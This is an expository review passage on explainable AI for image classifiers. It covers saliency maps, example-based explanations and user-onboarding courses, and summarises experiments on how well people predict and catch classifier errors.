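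Averaging the masks works better than picking the best one. In a picture of seven goldfish, a mask that reveals any one of them will score well, but the average reveals all seven. The averaged map can appear as a colour overlay, from red for the most important areas to blue for the least, or as a blur over the unimportant areas. Yang and colleagues tried both and found no significant difference in how well people predicted the network's answers.

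Other methods calculate the map from the network's internal workings, and some of their maps barely depend on what the network has learned. One check is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and redraw the map. The network can no longer recognise anything, so the map should change a great deal, but Adebayo and colleagues reported in 2018 that some maps hardly changed. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) cites this among the evidence that several methods fail basic "sanity checks". A map that fails can still look convincing if it follows the outlines of objects, because users expect those outlines to matter. Random masking is less prone to this problem because it uses only the network's scores. If the scores no longer depended on what was visible, the average of the masks would be nearly uniform.

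### Choosing examples by Bayesian Teaching

Bayesian Teaching treats an explanation as a lesson. The program contains a model of the learner and looks for examples that would lead this learner to the machine's answer. The probability of showing a particular set of examples is proportional to the chance that the lesson works:

$$P(E \mid y^*, x) = \frac{f_L(y^* \mid E, x)}{\sum_{E'} f_L(y^* \mid E', x)}$$

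Here $x$ is the picture, $y^*$ is the machine's label and $E$ is a set of examples. $f_L$ is the chance that the model learner, having seen only those examples, gives the picture the label $y^*$. The sum runs over all the candidate sets. If three candidates had $f_L$ values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the program would show them with probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%.

In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a set consisted of two training images from the category the machine had chosen and two from an alternative category. The model learner was a version of ResNet-50 that scores how well the picture fits with each pair. If the scores were 0.06 for two flagpoles and 0.02 for two barns, it would choose "flagpole" with a chance of 0.06 / 0.08, or 75%. The program evaluated up to a million sets for each picture. The researchers selected sets for which the chance was above 80%, which they called helpful,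 instead of drawing sets in proportion to the formula. Another group of participants saw "random" sets, with chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

When the machine is wrong, a helpful set of example pictures has to make the wrong answer look reasonable. If the network has labelled a barn "flagpole", the program looks for flagpole pictures that resemble this one and barn pictures that do not. A user may conclude that the network has confused the two, or may start to think the label might be right.

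### Effects on users' predictions

Yang and colleagues showed 631 people 150 pictures each. ResNet-50 had labelled 50 of them correctly and 100 incorrectly. For each picture, participants guessed which of two labels a "robot" had given it, and they never learned whether they were right. The table compares the 76 people who saw only the picture and the two labels with the 66 who also saw maps and helpful examples.

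| | No explanation | Maps and helpful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (machine right) | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Specificity (machine wrong) | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Fidelity (all pictures) | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Someone who labelled every picture correctly and always projected their own answer onto the machine would have had a fidelity of 33%, because two thirds of the machine's answers were wrong. A coin toss would have given 50%. The explanations therefore raised people's fidelity from about 50% to slightly above it, but people still failed to anticipate more than half of the machine's errors.

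Much of the improvement may have come from people becoming more suspicious of the machine in general. Without explanations, they predicted an error for 14.7% of its right answers and 32.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they did so for 21.1% and 44.0%. The odds of predicting an error thus rose by similar factors, about 1.5 for right answers and 1.6 for wrong ones. Telling people that the machine was wrong on two pictures out of three might have had much the same effect, but no group in the experiment was told this.

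Across all conditions, maps raised fidelity when the machine was wrong and lowered it when the machine was right. Showing examples made no significant difference overall. Helpful examples did better than random ones, but only on pictures the machine had labelled correctly.

Yang and colleagues argue that maps weaken belief projection in particular, as well as making people suspicious. To measure familiarity, seven other people had rated how easily they could tell each pair of categories apart. Without explanations, participants were more likely to expect a correct answer when the categories were familiar, as they would if they were projecting. Maps reduced this effect, so participants became more willing to expect an error on a picture they found easy themselves. Examples seemed most useful for unfamiliar categories that the machine had labelled correctly, such as two similar breeds of terrier,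 perhaps because users first had to learn the difference between them.

### Explanations for an accurate classifier

Few organisations would use a classifier that is wrong two times in three. The formula for fidelity can estimate how well the same explanations would work with a more accurate classifier, if sensitivity and specificity stayed as they were in the experiment. Yang and colleagues did not make this calculation.

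| Machine's accuracy | Fidelity without explanations | Fidelity with explanations | More errors anticipated, per 1,000 images | More correct answers doubted, per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58.9% | 61.4% | 57 | 32 |
| 70% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 34 | 45 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 75.4% | 11 | 57 |
| 95% | 82.6% | 77.2% | 6 | 60 |

With a machine that is 90% accurate, the explanations would lower fidelity from about 80% to 75%. They raise fidelity by 11.4 points on the machine's errors but lower it by 6.4 points on its correct answers, so they lower it overall when the machine's error rate is below 6.4 / (6.4 + 11.4), or about 36%.

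Lower fidelity can still be acceptable if errors are serious. At 90% accuracy, users would doubt five more correct answers for every additional error they anticipated. A hospital might accept that if each doubt only led to a second look, but an archive sorting thousands of ordinary pages might not.

The rates would probably change with a better machine. People who found it usually right might become less suspicious, with or without explanations, which could make the loss smaller or larger. The calculation therefore can't replace a test on the organisation's own classifier.

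### Maps for natural adversarial images

Users most need explanations when the machine is confident but wrong about something a person finds easy. Folke and colleagues, from the same research group, tested explanations on natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers confidently mislabel. In one, ResNet-50 mistook an accordion for a breastplate. The test used 89 pictures, split about evenly among adversarial errors, ordinary errors and correct answers. Of four groups of 40 people, one saw no explanation and the others saw maps, examples or both.

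The paper reports its results as regression coefficients. Converted to percentages, they give the following shares of correct predictions for a typical participant.

| | No explanation | Maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial errors | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Ordinary errors | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Correct answers | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

Maps were clearly better than examples, and adding examples to maps did not help. Folke and colleagues say the improvement from maps on adversarial images was about four times that from examples, but based on their coefficients it was only a little over twice as large.

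Maps also seem to have done more than make people generally suspicious. They doubled the odds that people would expect an error both when the machine was right and when it made an ordinary error, as general suspicion would, but raised those odds by a factor of 2.7 when it was wrong about an adversarial image. The researchers suggest that the network attends to strange features in adversarial images, which the map shows. Examples, by contrast, raised the odds of expecting an error almost fivefold when the machine was right, but only by a factor of about 1.6 when it was wrong about an adversarial image.

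### Nearest neighbours and users' own labels

In the baseball experiment, Glasgow and colleagues gave one group of participants a different kind of example. The classifier represents each picture as 4,096 numbers. The researchers reduced these numbers to a position on a flat map and showed this group the four pictures closest to the one in question. If the four pictures closest to a football match were all of baseball games, a user might guess that the classifier would label the match as baseball.

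In the last block, this group predicted 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for the control group. The difference is statistically reliable, but 14.3 is barely above the 14 that users would have scored by always trusting the classifier. People did better when most of the neighbours belonged to the category the classifier would choose and worse otherwise, so they were evidently using the neighbours even when these were misleading.

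The neighbours also changed how people labelled the pictures. The group shown neighbours labelled 98.9% of the pictures correctly in the first block, before any neighbours appeared, but only 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two blocks, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one picture, 56% of those who saw the neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues say that these users became "mechanomorphized".

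In the last block, users who saw the neighbours made about one and a half more correct predictions, but gave nearly one fewer correct label of their own. This loss is serious where a person is supposed to check the machine. An organisation that shows neighbours could ask users to record their own label first, which would preserve their independent judgement but not stop them from changing their minds afterwards.

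### How users read a map

Even a map that is accurate about the network may not tell users anything useful. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people compare it with the explanation they would have given themselves. A user starts with her own view of what the machine will say, which is mostly her own label. She then considers how well the map fits each possible label. In mathematical form:

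$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}, \qquad p(e \mid c, x) \propto \exp\big[-\lambda\,(1 - s_c)\big]$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is how likely she thought label $c$ was before seeing the map $e$. The similarity $s_c$ compares the map with the region she would have marked for that label, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly a poor match counts against the label.

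Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that the machine will call a picture "toaster" and a 30% chance that it will call it "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the region she would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the region she would mark for a quill. If $\lambda$ is 2, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by $e^{2 \times 0.5}$, or about 2.7. Her estimate for "quill" rises from 30% to 54%, so she now expects the error.

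The researchers tested the theory on the same 89 pictures. Separate groups outlined the regions they thought mattered for the correct label and for the wrong one. Another 41 people predicted the machine's answers without maps, and 46 did so with maps. Without maps, people expected the machine to give the correct label 73% of the time. For each picture, the theory predicted how often people with maps would be right about the machine's answer, and these predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual results.

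Part of that correlation comes from what people expected before they saw a map, and the researchers had fitted $\lambda$ to the same responses. A comparison with a simpler model, which used only those prior expectations, is more informative. The simpler model predicted people's answers to left-out pictures significantly less well. People were therefore responding to the content of particular maps, so suspicion cannot be the entire effect.

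Maps raised fidelity by about 14 points on the machine's errors and lowered it by about 3 points on correct answers. At these rates, maps would break even at an error rate of about 18%, half of what the 2021 experiment implies. The maps-only group of Folke and colleagues gives a break-even rate of about 14% for ordinary errors. The exact threshold is quite uncertain, but all three results imply that maps would lower overall fidelity for a classifier that is 95% accurate.

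Results varied considerably around these averages, and fidelity fell on 33 of the 89 pictures when people saw the map. According to the theory, this may be because a map can only correct a user's expectation if it differs from the one she would have drawn. If the network uses the right part of the picture and still gets the answer wrong, the map will match her explanation of the correct label and strengthen her mistaken prediction that the network will choose it. A developer could in principle withhold such maps, but would first need people to draw the expected regions for every picture.

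### Where maps help and where they do not

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,150 participants and three tasks that fits this account. It tested whether people could use maps to learn how a network generally classifies pictures, then apply what they had learned without maps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the network's classifications, then predicted how it would classify seven new ones. While studying, some also saw maps made by one of six methods. The table shows how accurate the last-round predictions were for two of these methods.

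| | No map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

The network that classified huskies and wolves had learned to use the background as a shortcut, because its training pictures linked each animal with snow or grass. The explanation maps highlighted the background, and people quickly understood what the network was doing. The leaf images were hard for people who knew no botany. Three of the methods, including SmoothGrad but not Grad-CAM, gave them a small but reliable advantage. On the fox images, where the network was wrong half the time, no method helped significantly.

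Colin and colleagues think the reason is that a map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the map marks a fox's ears, the user still does not know whether the network relied on their size, shape or colour. Across methods and tasks, maps were less useful when the marked regions of the two categories looked alike. The explanation is plausible, though with only three tasks, this pattern could have other causes. It also suggests that maps will reveal some shortcuts and not others. A map can mark snow because it occupies a particular part of the picture, but the hip X-rays described earlier carried traces of the scanner across the entire image, so a map would have no single place to mark.

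Developers often judge maps by their faithfulness, or how closely each map reflects the network's calculations. A common test deletes the pixels that the map ranks highest and checks how far the network's score drops. In the study by Colin and colleagues, maps that did well on this test were not more useful to people, and may have been slightly less so. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later comparison of three methods on ImageNet also found no agreement between measures of faithfulness and measures of human understanding.

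Those studies compared different methods, whose maps also differ in appearance. Baer and colleagues varied only how correct the maps were. They generated jagged curves, each with a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A coloured overlay marked where to look. For some of the 200 participants it covered exactly the right region, while for others it was shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it was right. Participants practised on twenty curves with feedback, then predicted how a simulated AI would classify twenty more.

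Participants were right 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An overlay that was only 70% right was close to useless. Even with perfect overlays, many people stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could say afterwards that the AI had looked for peaks and valleys. The task is artificial, and people have no experience of such curves to help them, but it does show that users can fail to learn a simple rule from explanations that contain no mistakes.

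### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In the experiments above, participants had to predict an answer they could not see. Users at work normally see the answer first, and the explanation then serves as an argument for it. This seems to change the explanation's effect considerably.

Kim, Meister and colleagues had nearly 1,000 people judge classifiers' answers using four kinds of explanation. Two were heatmaps, and two came from networks that compare parts of the picture with prototypes, which are typical patches from training images, such as the wing of a particular bird. When participants saw one answer with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations of wrong answers convincing. In a harder test, they had to pick the correct answer from four for the same picture, each with an explanation. They chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

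*HIVE* removed the category names so that people could not rely on what they already knew. This isolates the effect of the explanation, but it also prevents users from noticing that a label is wrong, which is their best way to catch an error. *HIVE* also simplified the prototype explanations, some of which were too complex for participants to follow. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants had to rate vague qualities on too fine a scale and that the display did not follow the networks' actual procedure. These objections apply mainly to the prototype methods and have little effect on the heatmap results.

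Knowing the subject does not always protect users. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with a classifier's advice and an explanation. Some saw three example pictures. These counted as correct if all three showed the species the classifier had named, even when the classifier was wrong about the bird, and as incorrect if they included other species.

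Correct examples made experts more likely to abandon a right answer when the classifier was wrong. Experts who had identified a bird correctly before the classifier gave the wrong species kept their own answer 29% of the time if the examples were correct, compared with 57% if they were incorrect. Three matching pictures made the wrong species look well supported, whereas a mixed set showed that something was wrong. The percentages are rough because each participant saw only twelve birds, but the difference was statistically significant.

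*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) also concludes that examples can make people overconfident in wrong suggestions. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), a study of image classification, found that explanations improved people's results while they worked with the machine, especially when it was certain. But the explanations also made people more likely to accept the machine's wrong answers, and they had no notable lasting benefit for learning.

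Explanations made people more suspicious in the experiments by Yang and colleagues but more accepting here, probably for two reasons. First, users who don't know the machine's answer can take a strange map as a sign of error, while users who have just read "Nashville warbler" will look for the warbler in whatever the map marks. Second, most of the pictures in the prediction experiments showed familiar objects, so people had a firm view of their own to compare with the map, whereas few people know what to look for in a warbler. No experiment here varied both factors together, so how much each contributes is unknown.

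When users accept more of an accurate classifier's answers, they avoid rejecting many right ones, but they also miss more of the few wrong ones they were there to catch. Greater suspicion has the opposite effects.

### Explanations written by language models

A written explanation can name the property that a map leaves out, such as a bird's grey head. This should help with Colin and colleagues' problem of "where" and "what". But a separate program often writes the text after the classifier has decided, so the text may describe the bird, or the species in general, rather than the reason for the classifier's answer. In the bird study, one explanation wrongly described the cerulean warbler as having a grey head.

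A knowledgeable user can at least check for such mistakes. Spitzer and colleagues found that written explanations misled people less than examples did. Experts whose own answer was right kept it slightly more often when the text correctly described the wrong species than when the text contained errors. With examples, the result was the reverse. The correctness of the text hardly affected how often non-experts followed good advice. The texts came from an older system designed to describe birds. Current language models write much more fluently, which could make their mistakes harder to spot.

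A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), added written explanations to the advice of a system that combines several kinds of input. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper counts these results as an improvement in appropriate reliance but notes that they do not show that people could tell good advice from bad. The explanations may only have made people somewhat more willing to agree.

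Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, compared explanations written by ChatGPT with several kinds of highlighting in a study of 136 people. An AI answered questions about a passage, and half its answers were right. No kind of explanation led to significantly better or worse results than another. On average, people who got no explanation did better than those who read ChatGPT's. The paper also cites an earlier review of nine experiments, in which adding explanations to the machine's answers did not significantly improve people's classifications.

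This task was to find answers in a text, not to classify images, and ChatGPT has changed a great deal since. But more capable models will not necessarily solve the problem. A program that can produce a convincing argument for a right answer can usually produce one for a wrong answer too, unless it can detect that the classifier has made a mistake.

### Satisfied users

Asking users whether explanations help them is a poor way to find out. In the study by Pafla and colleagues, the people who trusted the AI and liked its explanations most tended to do worst. This is partly because half of the AI's answers were wrong, so distrusting it helped. But participants who saw the least popular kind of explanation, machine-generated highlighting called integrated gradients, also had the highest average score.

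Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of the explanations matched their ability to predict the AI only when the overlays were fully correct. Users of a real system cannot know whether they are. Participants in *HIVE* would have switched from a classifier with explanations to one without them only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, even though the explanations had done little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

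## Training users to anticipate the machine's errors

Users have to judge an explanation anew for every answer, whereas training aims to teach them beforehand which kinds of input the machine tends to get wrong, so that they know when to check it even if the screen shows only a label. The approach predates today's image classifiers. In 2011, Mueller and the psychologist Gary Klein proposed an "experiential user guide", in which people learn the limits of software by working through cases. "Cognitive tutorials" for AI systems later developed the idea. Mueller's advice to show examples from both sides of each boundary belongs to the same tradition.

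### From a collection of errors to a lesson

In a course of this kind, the organisation collects the machine's errors, sorts them into groups, describes each group in words, teaches the descriptions with examples and feedback, and tests the users on new cases. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automated the grouping and the describing. One task was to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light.

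The errors have to come from images the classifier wasn't trained on, since it will do unusually well on its training images. Collecting errors takes longer when the classifier is more accurate. An archive whose classifier is right 99.14% of the time would need about 23,000 labelled pages to find 200 errors. The archive should also collect its staff's own labels, because there is no benefit in teaching people to distrust the machine on pages they would mislabel themselves. Mozannar and colleagues had 25 people judge road photographs, first without help and then with a detector's help. The results showed where people did better than the detector and where they already tended to ignore it.

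An archivist could sort the errors by hand, into faded pages or pages with stamps, for instance. The automated method places every image in CLIP's embedding space, where similar pictures lie close together, and looks for regions in which advice would improve most on people's present habits:

$$G = \sum_{i \in \text{region}} \left(\ell_i^{\text{habit}} - \ell_i^{\text{advice}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is 1 if the final answer on image $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. If people make 40 errors in a region by trusting the machine and would make 25 by ignoring it, the advice to ignore it has a gain of 15. The method also limits the size of each region and requires the same advice to be right for most of its images.

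A language model then describes the region from the captions of 15 images inside it and 5 outside. The program searches for counterexamples, the outside image that fits the description best and the inside image that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for them. For a region of empty highways at night, the first description did not mention that the roads were empty, because captions list only what is in a picture. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the language model revised the description to specify an uncongested highway.

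Each region becomes one lesson. The user sees an image from the region along with the machine's answer, makes her own judgment, and learns whether she and the machine were right. She then sees a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the machine, how accurate people and the machine are there, and a gallery of similar images. At the end she repeats the lessons she got wrong.

In the last step, the user does the prediction task on images that did not appear in the lessons. This tests whether she can apply a description or only remembers particular pictures. An untrained group takes the same test to show how much of her performance comes from practice alone.

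### Error patterns that people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) examined what makes a machine's errors learnable. They call the division between the inputs a machine gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary, and they used a game to test which boundaries people learn from experience. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Players could accept its answer, which earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that gave the correct answer but no money. Players could not tell on their own whether an object was defective, so they could only earn money by learning when Marvin failed.

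For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. She lost money on a small red circle and learned to reject those, then lost more on small blue ones. It took her about 45 rounds to settle on rejecting all small circles.

Players earned more when a single rule covered all the machine's errors, such as "red and square", than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since they had more possible rules to consider.

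Players had more trouble learning to anticipate Marvin's errors when those errors were partly random. They still improved with practice when Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the group's objects and made no errors outside the group. But when it failed on 85% of the group and 15% of all other objects, the share of players who made the right choice stayed near 50% throughout.

The payments may partly explain this last result. Accepting an answer that has a chance $p$ of being right earns $4p - 16(1-p)$ cents on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 80%. In that version, Marvin was right 85% of the time outside the group, so accepting its answers there earned an average of 1 cent each, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right there. Players who stopped trusting Marvin altogether therefore lost very little. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players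 to remove careless ones, which probably makes people look like better learners than they are.

The result is still worrying, because real classifiers nearly always fail on both sides of any simple boundary. One that often mislabels blurred pages will mislabel some sharp ones too. In the baseball experiment by Glasgow and colleagues, the control group hardly got better at predicting a real classifier. The evidence remains thin, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. But Marvin's players had to find the pattern themselves, whereas a course can tell people what it is.

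### Updates that make lessons out of date

What users have learned about a classifier may no longer be true after an update. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in a second paper, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, introduced the idea of a compatible update, which preserves the successes that users have come to rely on. The measure is

$$\text{compatibility} = \frac{\text{inputs that both versions get right}}{\text{inputs that the old version gets right}}$$

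Suppose the old version is right on 900 of 1,000 images. The new version corrects 90 of the 100 errors but makes 50 others, so it is right on 940. Its compatibility is 850 / 900, or about 94%, but 50 of its 60 errors fall on images where users had good reason to trust the old version.

The researchers tested this in the same game. An update after 75 rounds that broke the pattern players had learned lowered their performance, according to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*. Bansal (2021) reports in *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* that incompatible updates lowered performance even though the new version was more accurate, while compatible updates improved the results.

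Ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on the three high-stakes classification tasks that Bansal and colleagues tried. They found that developers can improve compatibility by adding a penalty for new errors to the training objective, and Microsoft describes cases in which this reduced accuracy only slightly. An organisation that rents a commercial model cannot retrain it in this way, but it can run both versions on the same test images before switching and revise its lessons to cover the new errors. This check is useful even when the two versions have similar overall accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were about equally accurate on Athreya and Malladi's 80 silhouettes, but must have given different answers to at least ten of them.

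### Teaching by selected examples

A course has room for only a few examples. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) presents a way to choose them. The method assumes that a user who meets a new case remembers the lessons from similar examples and follows the majority of them. If no example is similar enough, she falls back on her previous habit. The program starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the one that would most reduce this imaginary user's errors.

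Choosing one lesson at a time can miss the best combination, but not by an unlimited amount. If every region calls for one consistent decision, then

$$L_{\text{chosen}} \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) L_{\text{best}} + \tfrac{1}{e}\, L_{\text{none}}$$

where each $L$ is the number of errors left after the chosen lessons, after the best possible set of the same size, and after no lessons. If an untaught user makes 60 errors and the best nine lessons would reduce them to 20, the chosen nine leave at most 35. The guarantee applies only to a learner who behaves as the model assumes.

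In simulations, the lessons lost most of their benefit when the program had no information about where people make mistakes. With 30 lessons and full information, the simulated user's accuracy was 6.4 points below the best achievable, compared with 13.5 points without information about people's mistakes and 16.7 points when she relied on her old habits. This is another reason to collect the staff's own labels.

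Real people learned less reliably. The researchers recruited 150 people online to answer questions about short passages, with the option of letting an AI answer. The AI was simulated, and was always right on some of eleven topics and always wrong on the others. One group of 50 took nine lessons, in each of which they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and looked at two contrasting examples and a list of typical words. Then they wrote down a rule, which stayed on the screen during the test.

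Only 25 of the 50 wrote rules that named the right topics. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad (such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians), too narrow or about something else, and the other 11 wrote nothing intelligible. A comparison group was given examples from LIME, a method that highlights influential words, and 14 of its 50 members found the right rules.

The test scored each answer out of 100 by how closely its words matched the correct answer. The taught group averaged 58.2 and an untaught group 57.6. The comparison is imperfect because only the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. In the taught group, participants who had written accurate rules averaged 62.8 and the others 53.5. Part of that gap may reflect effort or ability, since people who read carefully enough to find the rule probably also answer questions better.

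Half the participants in this experiment missed the pattern, even though the errors were about as simple as possible, with each topic entirely right or entirely wrong. It therefore seems unwise to let users work out the rule from examples alone. Mozannar and colleagues reached the same conclusion and gave people the descriptions directly in their 2023 study.

### Short descriptions of failures

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested a simpler method. Whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, users saw a sentence beside its answer describing the weakness, for example that the AI confuses these two classes 80% of the time. Users did not have to remember the descriptions or decide which one applied. The researchers recommend that the descriptions be short, cover only common or serious failures, and include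 instructions for users.

Their 225 participants detected fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. In each task, a third worked alone, a third with an AI, and a third with the AI and descriptions of its behaviour. The AI was a mock-up that was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in another. Participants were told that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of these 30 cases.

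People given descriptions were more accurate on the reviews and the birds than people working alone, but not on the satellite images, where people working alone already scored about 90%. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any of the three tasks than that of people who had the AI without descriptions. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

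The benefit was clearest for two kinds of woodpecker. People could tell them apart when working alone, did worse when the AI gave them wrong answers, and recovered when the description warned them.

On the fake reviews, the descriptions did not help with the difficult groups at all. There were only two possible answers, so if the AI was right on 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, participants who reversed its answer on every such review would have been right on 80% of them. The descriptions would have been more useful if they had included advice to do this.

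### Traffic lights and exam questions

In their 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues tested the full course with two real AI systems. One was the traffic-light detector, with about 50 people in each group. The other was GPT-3.5, which answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. During the test, some participants also saw advice to use or ignore the machine whenever a case fell into one of the learned regions. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers.

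| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with machine, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with machine, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Lessons, plus advice on each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice on each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. People also took about 6 seconds per image instead of 8 and used the machine's answer somewhat more often. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions.

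It is less certain that the content of the traffic-light lessons caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples from a different grouping method, with feedback but no descriptions. They reached 80.4%, which was not significantly better than having no lessons, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity with the task does not explain the improvement. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the descriptions may have added little to the practice.

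The regions may also not have been the right ones. In a separate test, the researchers simulated people and machines with known strengths and weaknesses and checked how well their method recovered the corresponding regions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.02 on road photographs, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.17 on exam questions. The other methods also scored close to chance.

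For the exam questions, Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the wide gap in accuracy between people and GPT-3.5 left little for the lessons to improve. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and some explanations included a statement that it could not determine the answer, which already warned users. Everyone in the study, with or without lessons, had also seen a card with the AI's average accuracy and a description of its training data.

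### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason by checking each stage of the course separately. They began with whether GPT-3.5's errors formed groups worth teaching at all. For this they use two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all errors}}, \qquad \text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

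Coverage measures how much of the problem a lesson could address, and the error ratio measures how often its warning would be justified. A lesson about "difficult questions" might cover most errors but also warn against many correct answers, so a group needs to score well on both measures.

Suppose a machine makes 200 errors, 50 of them in a group of 100 inputs, and a better machine makes 40 errors, 10 of them in the same group.

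| | All errors | Errors among the group's 100 inputs | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 200 | 50 | 25% | 50 / 50 = 1.0 |
| Better model | 40 | 10 | 25% | 10 / 90 = 0.11 |

The group accounts for the same share of errors as before, but distrusting the better model there will be a mistake nine times out of ten. Stringham and colleagues treat a group as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning at least one answer in three is wrong. They stress that the cutoff should depend on the application.

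By that standard, teachable groups existed. Among the health subjects in MMLU, GPT-3.5 had two, which covered 36.7% of its errors. All the mathematics subjects qualified, so the useful lesson may simply have been not to rely on GPT-3.5 for mathematics. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 had five teachable groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors, while the more capable GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2%.

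The next experiment tested whether automatic methods could find these groups without the subject labels. The simplest method was to show GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. Another was the region-finding method of Mozannar and colleagues. A language model scored how well the resulting descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (a perfect match). Its ratings agreed closely with a human judge's.

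| Errors of | Known groups | Asking GPT-4o | Region-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.40 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.00 |

Stringham and colleagues consider a 4 good enough to teach from, but say that descriptions rated 3 often leave out something important. By that measure, the region-finding method never produced adequate descriptions, while asking GPT-4o did so for only one set of errors and came close for another. The comparison is a little unfair to region-finding, which is meant to find where people and machines differ rather than where the machine fails. The score also does not penalise false descriptions. A method could earn a 5 by listing every real group along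 with a dozen imaginary ones, and users would have to learn them all.

All these models are several generations old. Newer ones make fewer errors on such questions. They may also err on different questions and be better at describing their errors.

### What users learned from the exam lessons

Stringham and colleagues also questioned whether the accuracy of people's final answers was the right measure. A user may know that the machine is unreliable on a topic and still have no better answer. Suppose the machine is right on half the questions in a group, each with four options, and the user knows nothing about the subject. She will be right on about 17% of the questions if she rejects the machine's answer and guesses among the other three, but on 50% if she accepts it. She should keep accepting it, so her score would not change even if she had learned the lesson perfectly.

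They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 MMLU questions, and checked whether these choices matched where GPT-3.5 succeeded and failed. The participants then studied the descriptions from the 2023 experiment and answered the same 20 questions again in a new order. Eighteen of them did better the second time. The improvement averaged 20 points among people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points among the others.

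The same descriptions had earlier made no difference to people's final answers. Their poor quality therefore cannot be the only reason for that result, and users' inability to replace wrong answers is at least as plausible an explanation.

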